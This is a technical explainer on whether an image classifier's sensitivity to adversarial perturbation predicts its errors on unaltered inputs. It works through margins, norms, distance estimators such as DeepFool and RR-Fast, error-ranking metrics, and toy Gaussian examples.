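# Does sensitivity to adversarial perturbation predict a classifier's ordinary mistakes?

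## Ordinary errors, adversarial perturbations and the question that links them

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Such models read handwritten digits, name objects in photographs and sort medical scans by whether they show disease. They make mistakes on ordinary, unaltered pictures. Someone can also deliberately change a model's prediction by altering a picture so slightly that people can't see the difference, a weakness researchers have studied for more than a decade.

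Some pictures need a much smaller alteration than others to change a model's prediction. If the model also tends to misclassify these pictures when they are unaltered, then sensitivity to alteration could help identify likely mistakes. A hospital could measure it for every scan and send the most sensitive ones to a radiologist. Researchers working with cancer images have already removed the most sensitive fifth of a test set and reported higher accuracy on the rest. Whether the idea is sound depends on exactly what one measures, and several of the terms have more than one meaning in the literature.

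### What a classifier puts out

Suppose a model uses CT images to classify lung nodules, which are small round growths, as benign or malignant. The network's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. For one nodule, the logit is 2.0 for malignant and 0.8 for benign. The model predicts the class with the larger logit, which is malignant. The logit margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, in this case 1.2. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probability the model assigns to its predicted class, here 0.77, is the softmax confidence. If the pathologist then finds that the nodule was benign, the model has made a clean error, which means a wrong prediction on an unmodified input.

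With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin γ, through 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), so ranking images by confidence or by margin always gives the same order. With more classes, the two orders can differ. Logits of 2, 1 and 1 have the same margin as logits of 2, 1 and −3, but the confidence is 0.58 for the first set and 0.73 for the second.

A classifier's confidence is an unreliable estimate of its chance of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network was wrong on about 5% of the test images, and its confidence on those images averaged 80%. Correct predictions tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones, though, so confidence was still useful for ranking predictions by how likely they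 were to be right.

We can picture every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where the top two logits tie. In the nodule example, the confidence on the boundary is 0.5.

### Perturbations and their size

A perturbation is a change δ to an input x, which yields the new input x + δ. It is adversarial if someone has chosen it to change the prediction. A norm measures the perturbation's size by reducing the list of pixel changes to a single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three widely used norms, two of which matter here. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel.

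The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as smaller. Take an image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Changing one pixel by 0.03 gives a perturbation of size 0.03 in both norms. Changing all four pixels by 0.02 gives a size of 0.02 in L∞ and 0.04 in L2, so this perturbation is smaller than the first in L∞ but larger in L2. The two norms differ much more for images of realistic size. In a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every pixel by one step of the usual 256-step brightness scale gives a perturbation of size about 0.004 in L∞ and about 0.88 in L2. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 in both.

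Very small changes to an image can alter a classifier's prediction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that a change of 0.007 per pixel could change the prediction of GoogLeNet, a leading photo classifier of the time. On GoogLeNet's pixel scale, this was the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Such changes are effective mostly because of their direction. Even for harmless edits, size is a poor guide to effect. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied mild edits to CIFAR-10 images and recorded how often four standard networks changed their predictions. Brightening moved the images by an average L2 distance of 19.1 and changed 2.8% of predictions, while JPEG compression moved them by 9.3 and changed 21.7%. An adversary searches for the direction in which the smallest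 step changes the prediction.

### Adversarial distance

A flip is a change in the predicted class, compared with the model's own prediction on the unmodified input. Write ŷ(x) for the predicted class of x. The adversarial distance of x is then

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x),

the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction, in a stated norm. Adversarial sensitivity is the same quantity read the other way, so an input with a small adversarial distance is highly sensitive. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, gave this definition with the L2 norm and called the result the robustness of the classifier at x. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, use L∞ and speak of the robust radius or input-space margin. The words "adversarial distance" themselves need some care, because *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) uses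 them for something else, namely how much perturbation an image needs relative to what is typical for images of similar confidence.

A linear model shows how adversarial distance relates to the logits. Suppose the nodule image has only four pixels, and the malignant logit minus the benign logit is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, with weights 6, −6, 6 and −6. For this image the difference, or margin, is 1.2. Moving each pixel by 0.05 in the unfavourable direction lowers the margin by 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, which brings the image exactly to the boundary, so the L∞ distance is 0.05. The L2 distance is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, 1.2/12 = 0.1. Doubling all the weights and adjusting the constant so that the image keeps its logits would leave its margin and confidence unchanged but halve its adversarial distance.

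The margin is measured in the model's output and the distance in its input, and the steepness of the model converts one into the other. In a linear two-class model, the steepness is the same everywhere, so margin and distance rank all images in the same order. The steepness of a deep network varies from image to image, so the distance may carry information that the confidence lacks.

The definition of d(x) contains no true label. This is easy to overlook, because much of the literature describes adversarial examples as perturbed inputs that the model misclassifies. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the competing definitions by what one compares the new prediction with:

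- Prediction change compares it with the model's original prediction. This is the definition above, and the only one of the three that makes no use of the truth.
- Corrupted instance compares it with the true class of the original input.
- Error region compares it with the true class of the perturbed input. As *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, one usually cannot measure this, for want of labels for perturbed inputs.

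The three definitions agree when the model classifies x correctly and the perturbation is too small to alter what the picture shows. They differ on clean errors, which are the subject of this report. Under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions, an input that the model already gets wrong needs no perturbation, so its distance is zero. Every clean error would then rank lowest by construction, and a finding that small distances predict errors would be circular. Under the prediction-change definition, a misclassified nodule has a positive distance like any other, and because there are only two classes, changing the prediction corrects it.

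Leaving out the label also makes it possible to compute the distance for a new scan whose diagnosis is not yet known. But the distance measures only how stable the model's prediction is, and a stable prediction can be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, one of Kalita and Singh's networks classified 63% of the images correctly but kept its prediction through 91% of the mild edits. (One of the six edits, a tiny rotation, left these low-resolution images unchanged, which slightly inflates the 91%.) The edits were not adversarial, so this result does not measure d(x), but the same gap between stability and correctness can occur with d(x).

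### One hypothesis, three claims

The hypothesis linking the two weaknesses is that the inputs whose predicted labels change easily under perturbation are also the ones the model misclassifies when they are unperturbed. People who discuss it often conflate three claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim is that wrongly classified inputs lie closer to the decision boundary on average. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and Yan and Weng both report this pattern. For a ResNet-18, a common image network, Yan and Weng found a median L∞ distance of 0.00089 for correct predictions and 0.00017 for wrong ones. This fivefold difference is between group medians, so it doesn't establish whether distance can identify a wrong prediction on a single input, such as the scan a doctor is reading.

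A stronger claim is that adversarial distance ranks errors well. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a score ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. For the same ResNet-18 with the fivefold difference, adversarial distance had an AUROC of 0.83, so the wrong prediction was more stable than the correct one in about one pair out of six.

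The strongest claim is that adversarial distance ranks errors better than confidence does. This claim matters most when deciding whether to compute distance, because the classifier already gives a confidence with every prediction, while distance takes extra computation for each image. Confidence already ranks errors well. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.93 for it on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on the harder CIFAR-100. The two scores are also related. When Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, sorted test images into ten equal groups by adversarial distance, accuracy and average confidence both rose from group to group. A good AUROC for distance may therefore largely reflect information that confidence already provides.

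Yan and Weng's results include a case where distance to the decision boundary ranked errors respectably but less well than the model's confidence did. They trained networks with their own method, designed to pull misclassified images towards the boundary and push correct ones away from it, and then scored the same networks by distance and by confidence. On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-type network, distance had an AUROC of 0.96 and confidence 0.94. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, distance had an AUROC of 0.85 and confidence 0.87, although the training should have favoured distance. The ImageNet result gives no reason to prefer distance to confidence, which the model already supplies.

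### Scoring a ranking: ten examples

AUROC is one of several measures in use, and they can disagree. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model classifies ten images, seven correctly and three wrongly. One ranking orders the images by adversarial distance, from largest to smallest, and another by confidence, from highest to lowest. Each row of the table includes one more image than the row above it.

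| Images kept | Added by distance | Error rate among kept | Added by confidence | Error rate among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0% | correct | 0% |
| 2 | correct | 0% | correct | 0% |
| 3 | correct | 0% | correct | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 25% | correct | 0% |
| 5 | correct | 20% | correct | 0% |
| 6 | correct | 17% | wrong | 17% |
| 7 | correct | 14% | wrong | 29% |
| 8 | wrong | 25% | correct | 25% |
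| 9 | correct | 22% | wrong | 33% |
| 10 | wrong | 30% | correct | 30% |

The AUROC compares each of the seven correct predictions with each of the three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The distance ranking places the correct prediction higher in 16 of them, so its AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. The confidence ranking also does so in 16 pairs, so the two rankings are equally good by this measure.

Coverage is the share of inputs on which one keeps the model's prediction, so keeping eight images out of ten is a coverage of 80%. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the kept images against coverage, and the table lists its points. At 80% coverage both rankings have an error rate of 25%, so accuracy has risen from 70% to 75%. The other two images can be deferred, which means they go to a person or another system, or excluded, which means someone deletes them from the test set before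 computing accuracy. The calculated accuracy is the same either way, but only deferral gives the patients behind those two images an answer.

The AURC is the area under the risk–coverage curve, and lower is better. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) computes it by ranking the samples by certainty, taking the error rate among the most certain share at each coverage, and integrating. With ten images, the integral is the average of the ten error rates. The AURC is 0.153 for distance and 0.134 for confidence, so confidence now does better. The difference comes from the error ranked fourth by distance, which also counts towards the error rate in every row below it.

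Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. In a list of ten, an error in first place adds 0.29 to the AURC and an error in last place adds 0.01. They propose dividing the number of kept errors by the size of the whole test set instead of by the number of images kept. Both rankings in the table then score 0.11, so they tie again. Whether the extra weight is a flaw depends on the use, since a hospital may most want to avoid wrong diagnoses that are very stable.

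AURC also depends on the model's accuracy. Even with a perfect ranking, the lowest possible AURC is 0.065 for a model that makes three errors in ten predictions and 0.01 for a model that makes one. A more accurate model can therefore have a lower AURC even if its confidence scores are no better at separating errors from correct predictions, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) prefers AUROC for this reason. A common correction is to subtract the lowest AURC possible at the model's accuracy. Traub and colleagues note that AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it ignores accuracy altogether.

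The remaining measure, FPR95, is the share of correct predictions rejected when the threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of the errors. With only three errors, all of them must be caught. Under the distance ranking, that means rejecting everything from fourth place down, including four of the seven correct predictions (57%). Under the confidence ranking, it means rejecting everything from sixth place down, including two of the seven (29%). Yan and Weng use this definition. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) uses the same name for the reverse quantity, the share of errors accepted when 95% of the correct predictions are kept. By that definition, two of the three errors are accepted under the distance ranking and all three under the confidence ranking, so distance now does better than confidence. Anyone comparing FPR95 figures from different papers has to check which definition each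 paper uses.

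## How the smallest flipping perturbation is measured

Adversarial distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that flips a prediction. Even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values that could change, so there are too many possible perturbations to try them all. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the smallest one. No such formula exists for a deep network, so researchers search for a small perturbation that flips the prediction and use its size as the distance. Many of the search methods use the linear formula in at least one step.

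### The linear formula

In a linear two-class model, a perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ, which is the sum of the pixel changes, each multiplied by its weight. Hölder's inequality, a standard result, says that this change is at most ‖w‖* ‖δ‖, where ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that measures δ. The L2 norm is its own dual. The dual of L∞ is L1, the sum of the absolute values. A flip requires a change large enough to cancel the margin γ, so no perturbation smaller than γ/‖w‖* can cause one. A perturbation of that size just reaches the boundary, and therefore

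d(x) = γ / ‖w‖*.

For the four-pixel nodule image of the previous section, the absolute weights add up to 24 and the L∞ distance is 1.2/24 = 0.05, as before. (The formula ignores the limits on brightness. A black pixel can't get darker, so the true distance is sometimes a little larger.)

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary, and the distance to the nearest one is the size of the smallest flipping perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write this distance as the minimum, over all rival classes k, of the top logit minus the logit of k, divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights. The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose the nodule classifier has a third class, scar tissue, and the logits are 2.0 for malignant, 0.8 for benign and 0.5 for scar. If the dual norms of the weight differences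 are 20 for benign and 42 for scar, the boundary with benign lies at 1.2/20 = 0.06 and the boundary with scar at 1.5/42 = 0.036. The smallest perturbation therefore changes the prediction to scar, although benign has the higher logit.

### DeepFool: repeating the linear step

As an image changes, a network's logits change at a nearly constant rate, but only over short distances. DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, computes the gradient of each logit at the current image, treats the network as linear, and uses the formula to move the image to the nearest boundary. If the prediction hasn't changed, it repeats the step from the new position. With two classes, this is a version of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

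Suppose that moving every pixel of the nodule image by t, in one fixed direction, leaves a gap of 1.5 − 42t + 200t² between the malignant and scar logits. The gap closes at t = 0.0456. At t = 0 it shrinks at a rate of 42, so DeepFool's first step goes to 1.5/42 = 0.036. There the gap is 0.26 and shrinks at a rate of 28, so the next step goes to 0.0449, and the one after that to 0.0456. These steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so the algorithm then multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to move the image across.

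If the curve had bent the other way, the first step would have overshot the boundary. DeepFool stops as soon as the prediction changes and doesn't go back to look for a closer crossing. It also moves at each step toward whichever boundary looks nearest from the current point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the method is greedy and doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, though they found that it usually needed fewer than three steps and gave smaller perturbations than the methods they compared it with.

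### Two kinds of attack

Researchers call any algorithm that searches for such a perturbation an attack, even when they only want to measure something. DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, which means that it tries to make the perturbation as small as possible while changing the prediction. The difficulty is that a prediction either changes or doesn't, and this gives an optimiser no slope to follow. The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaces the yes-or-no condition with a penalty. In its L2 form it minimises

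‖δ‖² + c · max(γ(x + δ), 0),

where γ is the gap between the original class and its strongest rival. If c is too small, the optimiser settles for a tiny perturbation that flips nothing. If c is too large, it pays too little attention to size. The attack therefore runs repeatedly with different values of c, which makes it slow.

Like DeepFool, FAB (fast adaptive boundary) treats the network as linear at each step, but it keeps pixel brightness within the allowed range and pulls each step back towards the original image. After crossing the boundary, it moves part of the way back and looks for a nearer crossing.

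A fixed-budget attack searches for a perturbation no larger than a chosen size ε that flips the prediction. The simplest is FGSM, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a class, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any pixel that has moved by more than ε back within that limit. Each run gives only success or failure at one budget, so to get a distance, one runs the attack at different budgets and finds the smallest one that works.

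Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, giving each about 2,000 passes through the network per image. For fixed-budget attacks, which search within a set perturbation size, they doubled that size after a failure and halved it after a success until they had one of each, then repeatedly tried the midpoint, for ten search steps in all. They scored every attack against the smallest perturbation any attack found for each image. A score of 100% means an attack always matched this best result.

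For L∞ on CIFAR-10, a refined form of PGD that targets several rival classes in turn scored highest, at 97.6%. Fixed-budget attacks can thus measure distances very well when combined with a search. FGSM scored 62.9%, and the version of DeepFool in Foolbox, a widely used software library, scored 46.8%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, because different attacks work best on different images.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore combine attacks and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. One of their attacks starts at the distance the linear formula predicts, then shrinks it after each success and expands it after each failure. With 12,000 passes per image, their combinations scored between 99.1% and 99.9% for L∞ on 13 models they had not used to choose the combinations.

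These benchmarks measure the smallest perturbation that makes the prediction differ from the true label, so an image that the model already gets wrong has distance zero. The scores therefore show how well an attack measures distance only for correct predictions. Distances for wrong predictions may be easier or harder to measure.

### RR-BS and RR-Fast

Thousands of passes per image are too many if the distance is to accompany every prediction. Yan and Weng designed two cheaper estimators of the L∞ distance for this purpose. Both compute a single gradient, at the unmodified image, using the model's own prediction ŷ as the label. Its sign gives a direction

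s = sign(∇ₓ CE(x, ŷ)),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. Each entry of s is +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient vanishes), so moving the image to x + ts changes every pixel by at most t. The search for a perturbation in thousands of dimensions becomes a search for one number.

RR-BS finds this number by trial, starting with a small budget and doubling it until the prediction changes. The distance along s then lies between the last budget that left the prediction unchanged and the first that changed it. RR-BS repeatedly tests the midpoint of this interval, halving it each time. Yan and Weng allow 25 forward passes per image for the whole search. They also tried replacing FGSM with PGD, which takes longer because it computes new gradients at every budget.

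RR-Fast replaces the trials with a linear estimate. Write h_i(t) for the logit of class i at x + ts. One extra forward pass, at t = α = 0.01, gives the approximate rate at which each logit changes:

h′_i ≈ (h_i(α) − h_i(0)) / α.

The straight lines for ŷ and a rival class i cross at

q_i = (h_ŷ(0) − h_i(0)) / (h′_i − h′_ŷ).

If q_i is negative, the rival class is falling further behind the predicted class, and q_i counts as infinite. The estimate is the smallest q_i. (Yan and Weng print the denominator with the opposite sign, but solving for the crossing point gives the form above.) The computation takes one backward pass and two forward passes.

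In the nodule example, suppose that s is the direction used above and that the logits at t = 0.01 are as follows.

| Class | Logit at t = 0 | Logit at t = 0.01 | Rate of change | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant (predicted) | 2.0 | 1.9 | −10 | – |
| Benign | 0.8 | 0.9 | +10 | 1.2/20 = 0.060 |
| Scar | 0.5 | 0.8 | +30 | 1.5/40 = 0.0375 |

RR-Fast returns 0.0375. RR-BS, starting at 0.01, finds no flip at 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04, but finds one at 0.08. It then tests 0.06 (flip), 0.05 (flip), 0.045 (no flip) and 0.0475 (flip), so after eight tests the smallest flipping perturbation is known to lie between 0.045 and 0.0475. The true value in this direction is 0.0456. RR-Fast is 18% too low because it extrapolates from the rate at which the gap first closes, and the gap closes more and more slowly.

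### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact values

A perturbation that flips the prediction proves that the distance is at most its size. A failed search doesn't establish a lower bound, because a smaller perturbation might flip the prediction in a direction the attack didn't test. Attacks therefore give only upper bounds on the distance. In the example, RR-BS shows that the distance is at most 0.0475, but a perturbation of size 0.03 in a direction other than s may also flip the prediction. RR-Fast doesn't give even an upper bound, because it never tests whether the prediction changes at the distance it returns.

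Reluplex, a verification program, can prove that no perturbation below a given size flips a network's prediction. The method in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) starts from a flip found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, then uses Reluplex in a bisection search to find the minimum size to a chosen precision.

Computing the smallest flipping perturbation exactly can be very slow. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Reluplex can take a few hours for a single data point on a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, and the problem is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every network. The method in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) was 100 to 1,000 times faster on handwritten digits, but these images are much simpler than photographs or scans.

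Verifiers that use less computation give only a lower bound, a size below which no perturbation can flip the prediction. In the same comparison on digits, the best lower bounds were well below the true minimum, and the gap was larger for deeper networks. The distances for the networks in this report are therefore estimates from attacks, with no proof of how close they are to the minimum.

If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the images would still be ranked correctly, but a factor that varies between images can change their order. Suppose one image has a true distance of 0.010 and another 0.012. If the search overshoots by 50% on the first and 10% on the second, the estimates are 0.0150 and 0.0132, and the two images swap places in the ranking.

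### What can change the order of images

Gradient masking can make the errors in measured distances very uneven. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term for defences that hide a model's useful gradients, so that an attack can't find a good direction even though flips exist nearby. Masking can also happen by accident. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, took a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and divided its logits by a very small number, called a temperature. This raises the model's confidence to nearly 100% but changes none of its predictions, so the true distances stay the same. Yet its accuracy under an attack that replaces words rose from 18% to 54%, because the attack missed flips it had found before.

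The same can happen with images. As confidence approaches 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient still works, but if floating-point arithmetic rounds it to zero, the attack leaves the image unchanged. The search then finds no flip at any budget and assigns the image a very large distance. This affects the most confident predictions, so a confident error could be among the images that seem safest. DeepFool avoids the problem because it takes gradients of the logits directly. Dividing the logits by a larger temperature before computing the loss also helps.

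Differences between software libraries can matter as much as differences between attacks. In the AttackBench tests on CIFAR-10 with the L1 norm, one library's version of the APGD attack scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%. The weaker version used five random starting points at every budget instead of one, so it ran out of passes before trying small budgets. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise users to check an implementation carefully before relying on it.

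A coarse grid of budgets creates ties between images with different distances. Suppose someone tests only L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which are natural steps for 8-bit images, and records the first one that flips each prediction. Images with distances of 0.0045 and 0.0075 would both get a score of 2/255, or about 0.0078. For the ResNet-18 of the previous section, more than half of all the images would tie at the first budget if its distances refer to pixels between 0 and 1, because the medians for correct and wrong predictions would both be below 1/255, or about 0.0039.

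AUROC counts a tie between a correct and a wrong prediction as half a success, so ties pull it towards 0.5. Ties can also make a cut-off arbitrary. If one sets aside the most sensitive fifth of the images, the choice among those tied at the cut-off may depend on the order of the files.

Ties also occur at the other end of the scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM could not flip all the images even with a very large ε. Because any search must stop at some maximum ε, all the images it never flips get the same maximum distance.

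The measured size of a perturbation depends on how the inputs are scaled. Multiplying all pixel values by 255 multiplies all distances by 255, which doesn't change how images rank by sensitivity. But many networks first divide each colour channel by its own constant, and the ranking can depend on whether one measures the perturbation before or after this step. Suppose the constants are 0.25 for red and 0.20 for blue. The prediction for one image flips when its red values change by 0.020, and the prediction for another flips when its blue values change by 0.018, so the second image is more sensitive. After the division the changes are 0.08 and 0.09, and the first image is more sensitive.

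Scaling each image separately can have a larger effect. Some medical pipelines stretch every scan to the full brightness range, which multiplies distances more for low-contrast scans than for high-contrast ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the size of each perturbation by the norm of the image before averaging over a dataset. Two images with norms of 10 and 25 that both have an L2 distance of 0.5 then have relative distances of 0.05 and 0.02.

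The choice of norm can also change which of two images counts as more sensitive. The linear formula divides the margin by the sum of the absolute gradient entries to get the L∞ distance, and by the square root of the sum of their squares to get the L2 distance. For example, two four-pixel images might both have a margin of 1.2, with absolute gradient entries of 6, 6, 6 and 6 for the first and 15, 1, 1 and 1 for the second. The first image is more sensitive in L∞, where the distances are 0.050 and 0.067, but the second is more sensitive in L2, where they are 0.100 and 0.079. This reversal can occur only if the gradient differs between images, as it does in a deep network.

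### Speed against accuracy

Yan and Weng tested whether, given these sources of error, a careful search ranks mistakes much better than a rough one. They used CIFAR-10 and the specially trained WideResNet from the previous section, and ran every estimator on the same two graphics processors.

| Estimator | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC × 1000 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR-BS with PGD | 0.9649 ± 0.0028 | 13.5% | 1.14 | 9.0 |
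| FAB | 0.9634 ± 0.0013 | 14.3% | 1.27 | 17.7 |
| RR-BS with FGSM | 0.9585 ± 0.0034 | 13.7% | 1.60 | 59.6 |
| DeepFool | 0.9583 ± 0.0039 | 17.2% | 1.42 | 6.0 |
| RR-Fast | 0.9574 ± 0.0042 | 16.2% | 1.53 | 824.7 |

RR-Fast was about 90 times as fast as the PGD search, and its AUROC was less than 0.01 lower. For 10,000 images, that means 12 seconds instead of 18 minutes. The AUROCs of the FGSM search, DeepFool and RR-Fast are too close to tell apart, given standard deviations of about 0.004 over three runs. DeepFool was the slowest, probably because it needs a gradient for each of the ten classes at every step.

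A rough estimate can therefore rank errors nearly as well as a careful one. This makes sense if correct and wrong predictions usually lie at very different distances from the boundary. For the ResNet-18, the median distances differed by a factor of five, so a 20% error in the estimate would seldom change the order of a typical correct prediction and a typical wrong one. RR-Fast seems to work despite considerable inaccuracy. Its α of 0.01 is more than ten times the ResNet-18's median distance for correct predictions, so for a typical image it would measure the rate of change over a distance extending far beyond the boundary.

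The gap between the two searches is larger in AURC, where lower is better. The lowest AURC possible at this network's accuracy of 97.6% is about 0.29 on the table's scale. The PGD search exceeds that minimum by 0.85 and RR-Fast exceeds it by 1.24, nearly 50% more. Since AURC depends most on errors near the top of the ranking, the PGD search probably left fewer mistakes among the predictions that look most stable.

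The comparison covers only one network and one dataset. Yan and Weng's training method uses FGSM perturbations of size 0.001, which may have helped the rough methods, RR-BS and RR-Fast, by making the network behave more predictably in the direction they search. Networks trained to withstand perturbations of 8/255, a common target, have much larger distances, so RR-Fast would have to extend its straight line much further and its estimates could be off by more.

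## Why inputs near the decision boundary should be wrong more often, and when they are not

Measuring adversarial distance helps to find mistakes only if a classifier misclassifies inputs near its decision boundary more often than inputs far from it. We can expect this because a good classifier puts its boundary in the middle of the region where two classes overlap, and inputs in that region could belong to either class.

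### Two overlapping classes

Suppose a scan yields a single number x for each lung nodule. x follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 for malignant nodules and −1 for benign ones. Half of all nodules are malignant. The most accurate classifier predicts malignant when x is positive and benign when x is negative, so the boundary is at 0 and the adversarial distance is d = |x|. Its accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

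Take a nodule at x = d, which the classifier calls malignant. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is benign is the height of the benign curve at d divided by the sum of the heights of both curves. The heights are proportional to e^(−(d+1)²/2) for benign and e^(−(d−1)²/2) for malignant. The first divided by the second is e^(−2d), and therefore

P(error at distance d) = 1 / (1 + e^(2d)).

The chance of an error is 50% on the boundary, about 45% at a distance of 0.1 from it, 12% at 1 and 2% at 2. It never exceeds 50%, so the classifier is at least as likely to be right as wrong about even the most sensitive nodule.

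Now suppose someone removes the 20% of nodules nearest the boundary (those with d below 0.41). For 10,000 nodules, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Nodules | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 1,587 | 84.1% |
| Removed | 2,000 | 799 | 60% |
| Kept | 8,000 | 788 | 90.2% |

Accuracy rises by six percentage points, even though no other rule based on x makes fewer errors than this classifier. All of its errors come from the overlap between the classes, so this kind of gain isn't evidence that the model was fragile or that the removed inputs exposed a weakness in it. The classifier was wrong about roughly 40% of the removed nodules and right about the other 60%.

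Distance to the boundary doesn't rank the errors perfectly even in this example, where we know the distance exactly. Its AUROC is 0.80, and no other score computed from x can do better, because some malignant nodules look very benign.

The same calculation holds in many dimensions if both classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal size, because only the position along the line between their centres matters. The best classifier can also make errors when the classes aren't Gaussian, as with the two overlapping balls that Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analyse in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. The less the classes overlap, the faster errors become rare away from the boundary. With means of +2 and −2, the chance of an error at distance 1 is 2% instead of 12%, so distance alone doesn't determine the probability of error.

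### Errors far from the boundary

In this example, the true class becomes more certain as x moves away from 0. But a model that has not learned some pattern in the data can also be wrong far from its boundary. Suppose that 5% of malignant nodules belong to a subtype that was absent from the training data, and that their values of x centre on −3, far on the benign side of the boundary, which stays at 0. Among nodules that the classifier calls benign, the chance of an error is now 12% at distance 1, 6% at distance 2 and 27% at distance 3. The classifier gets nearly all nodules of this subtype wrong, and removing the 20% of nodules nearest the boundary would remove almost none of them.

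Wrong labels in a test set also produce apparent errors far from the boundary. If a random 2% of the labels in the original example are wrong, the rate of apparent errors at distance 3 rises from 0.25% to 2.2%. About nine in ten of those apparent errors are correct predictions with an incorrect label.

Mislabelled training images can have the opposite effect. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) gave random wrong labels to 20% of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and to 10% of those in CIFAR-10, then trained networks until nearly all the predictions matched the labels, including the wrong ones. The mislabelled images lay closer to the boundary than the others, probably because each is surrounded by images of its real class and the network has to fit a small region around it. So a mislabelled image is probably near the boundary if the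 network has learned the wrong label, and far from it if the network confidently predicts a different class.

Theunissen and colleagues also replaced some training images with random noise. The noise images lay close to the boundary too, but they hardly affected accuracy on new images. The suggested reason for their closeness is that they have no similar images nearby, so training does little to push the boundary away from them. A small distance to the boundary can therefore mean that an input is unusual, even if its class is not in doubt.

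### Steepness that varies between images

In the Gaussian example, a model that outputs the correct probabilities has a logit margin of exactly 2d, so margin and distance put the nodules in the same order. The two orders can differ in a deep network because the gradient varies from image to image.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a limit on the gradient doesn't guarantee that margin and distance to the decision boundary rank inputs in the same order. For example, if the margin can change by at most 40 per unit of distance, two images at distances of 0.03 and 0.05 can have margins of up to 1.2 and 2.0. If their actual margins are 1.2 and 0.8, the first image is more sensitive by distance, but the second is more sensitive by margin.

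To find out how often this happens, Ngnawé and colleagues examined 32 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images so that small perturbations no longer flip the predictions. They estimated L∞ distances with the FAB attack and compared them with the logit margins using Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For 30 of the networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the two scores ordered roughly 84% to 92% of pairs the same way. For the other two, τ was 0.28 and 0.43, which corresponds to only 64% and 72% of pairs. Both of these networks were trained with methods designed to enlarge the distances directly.

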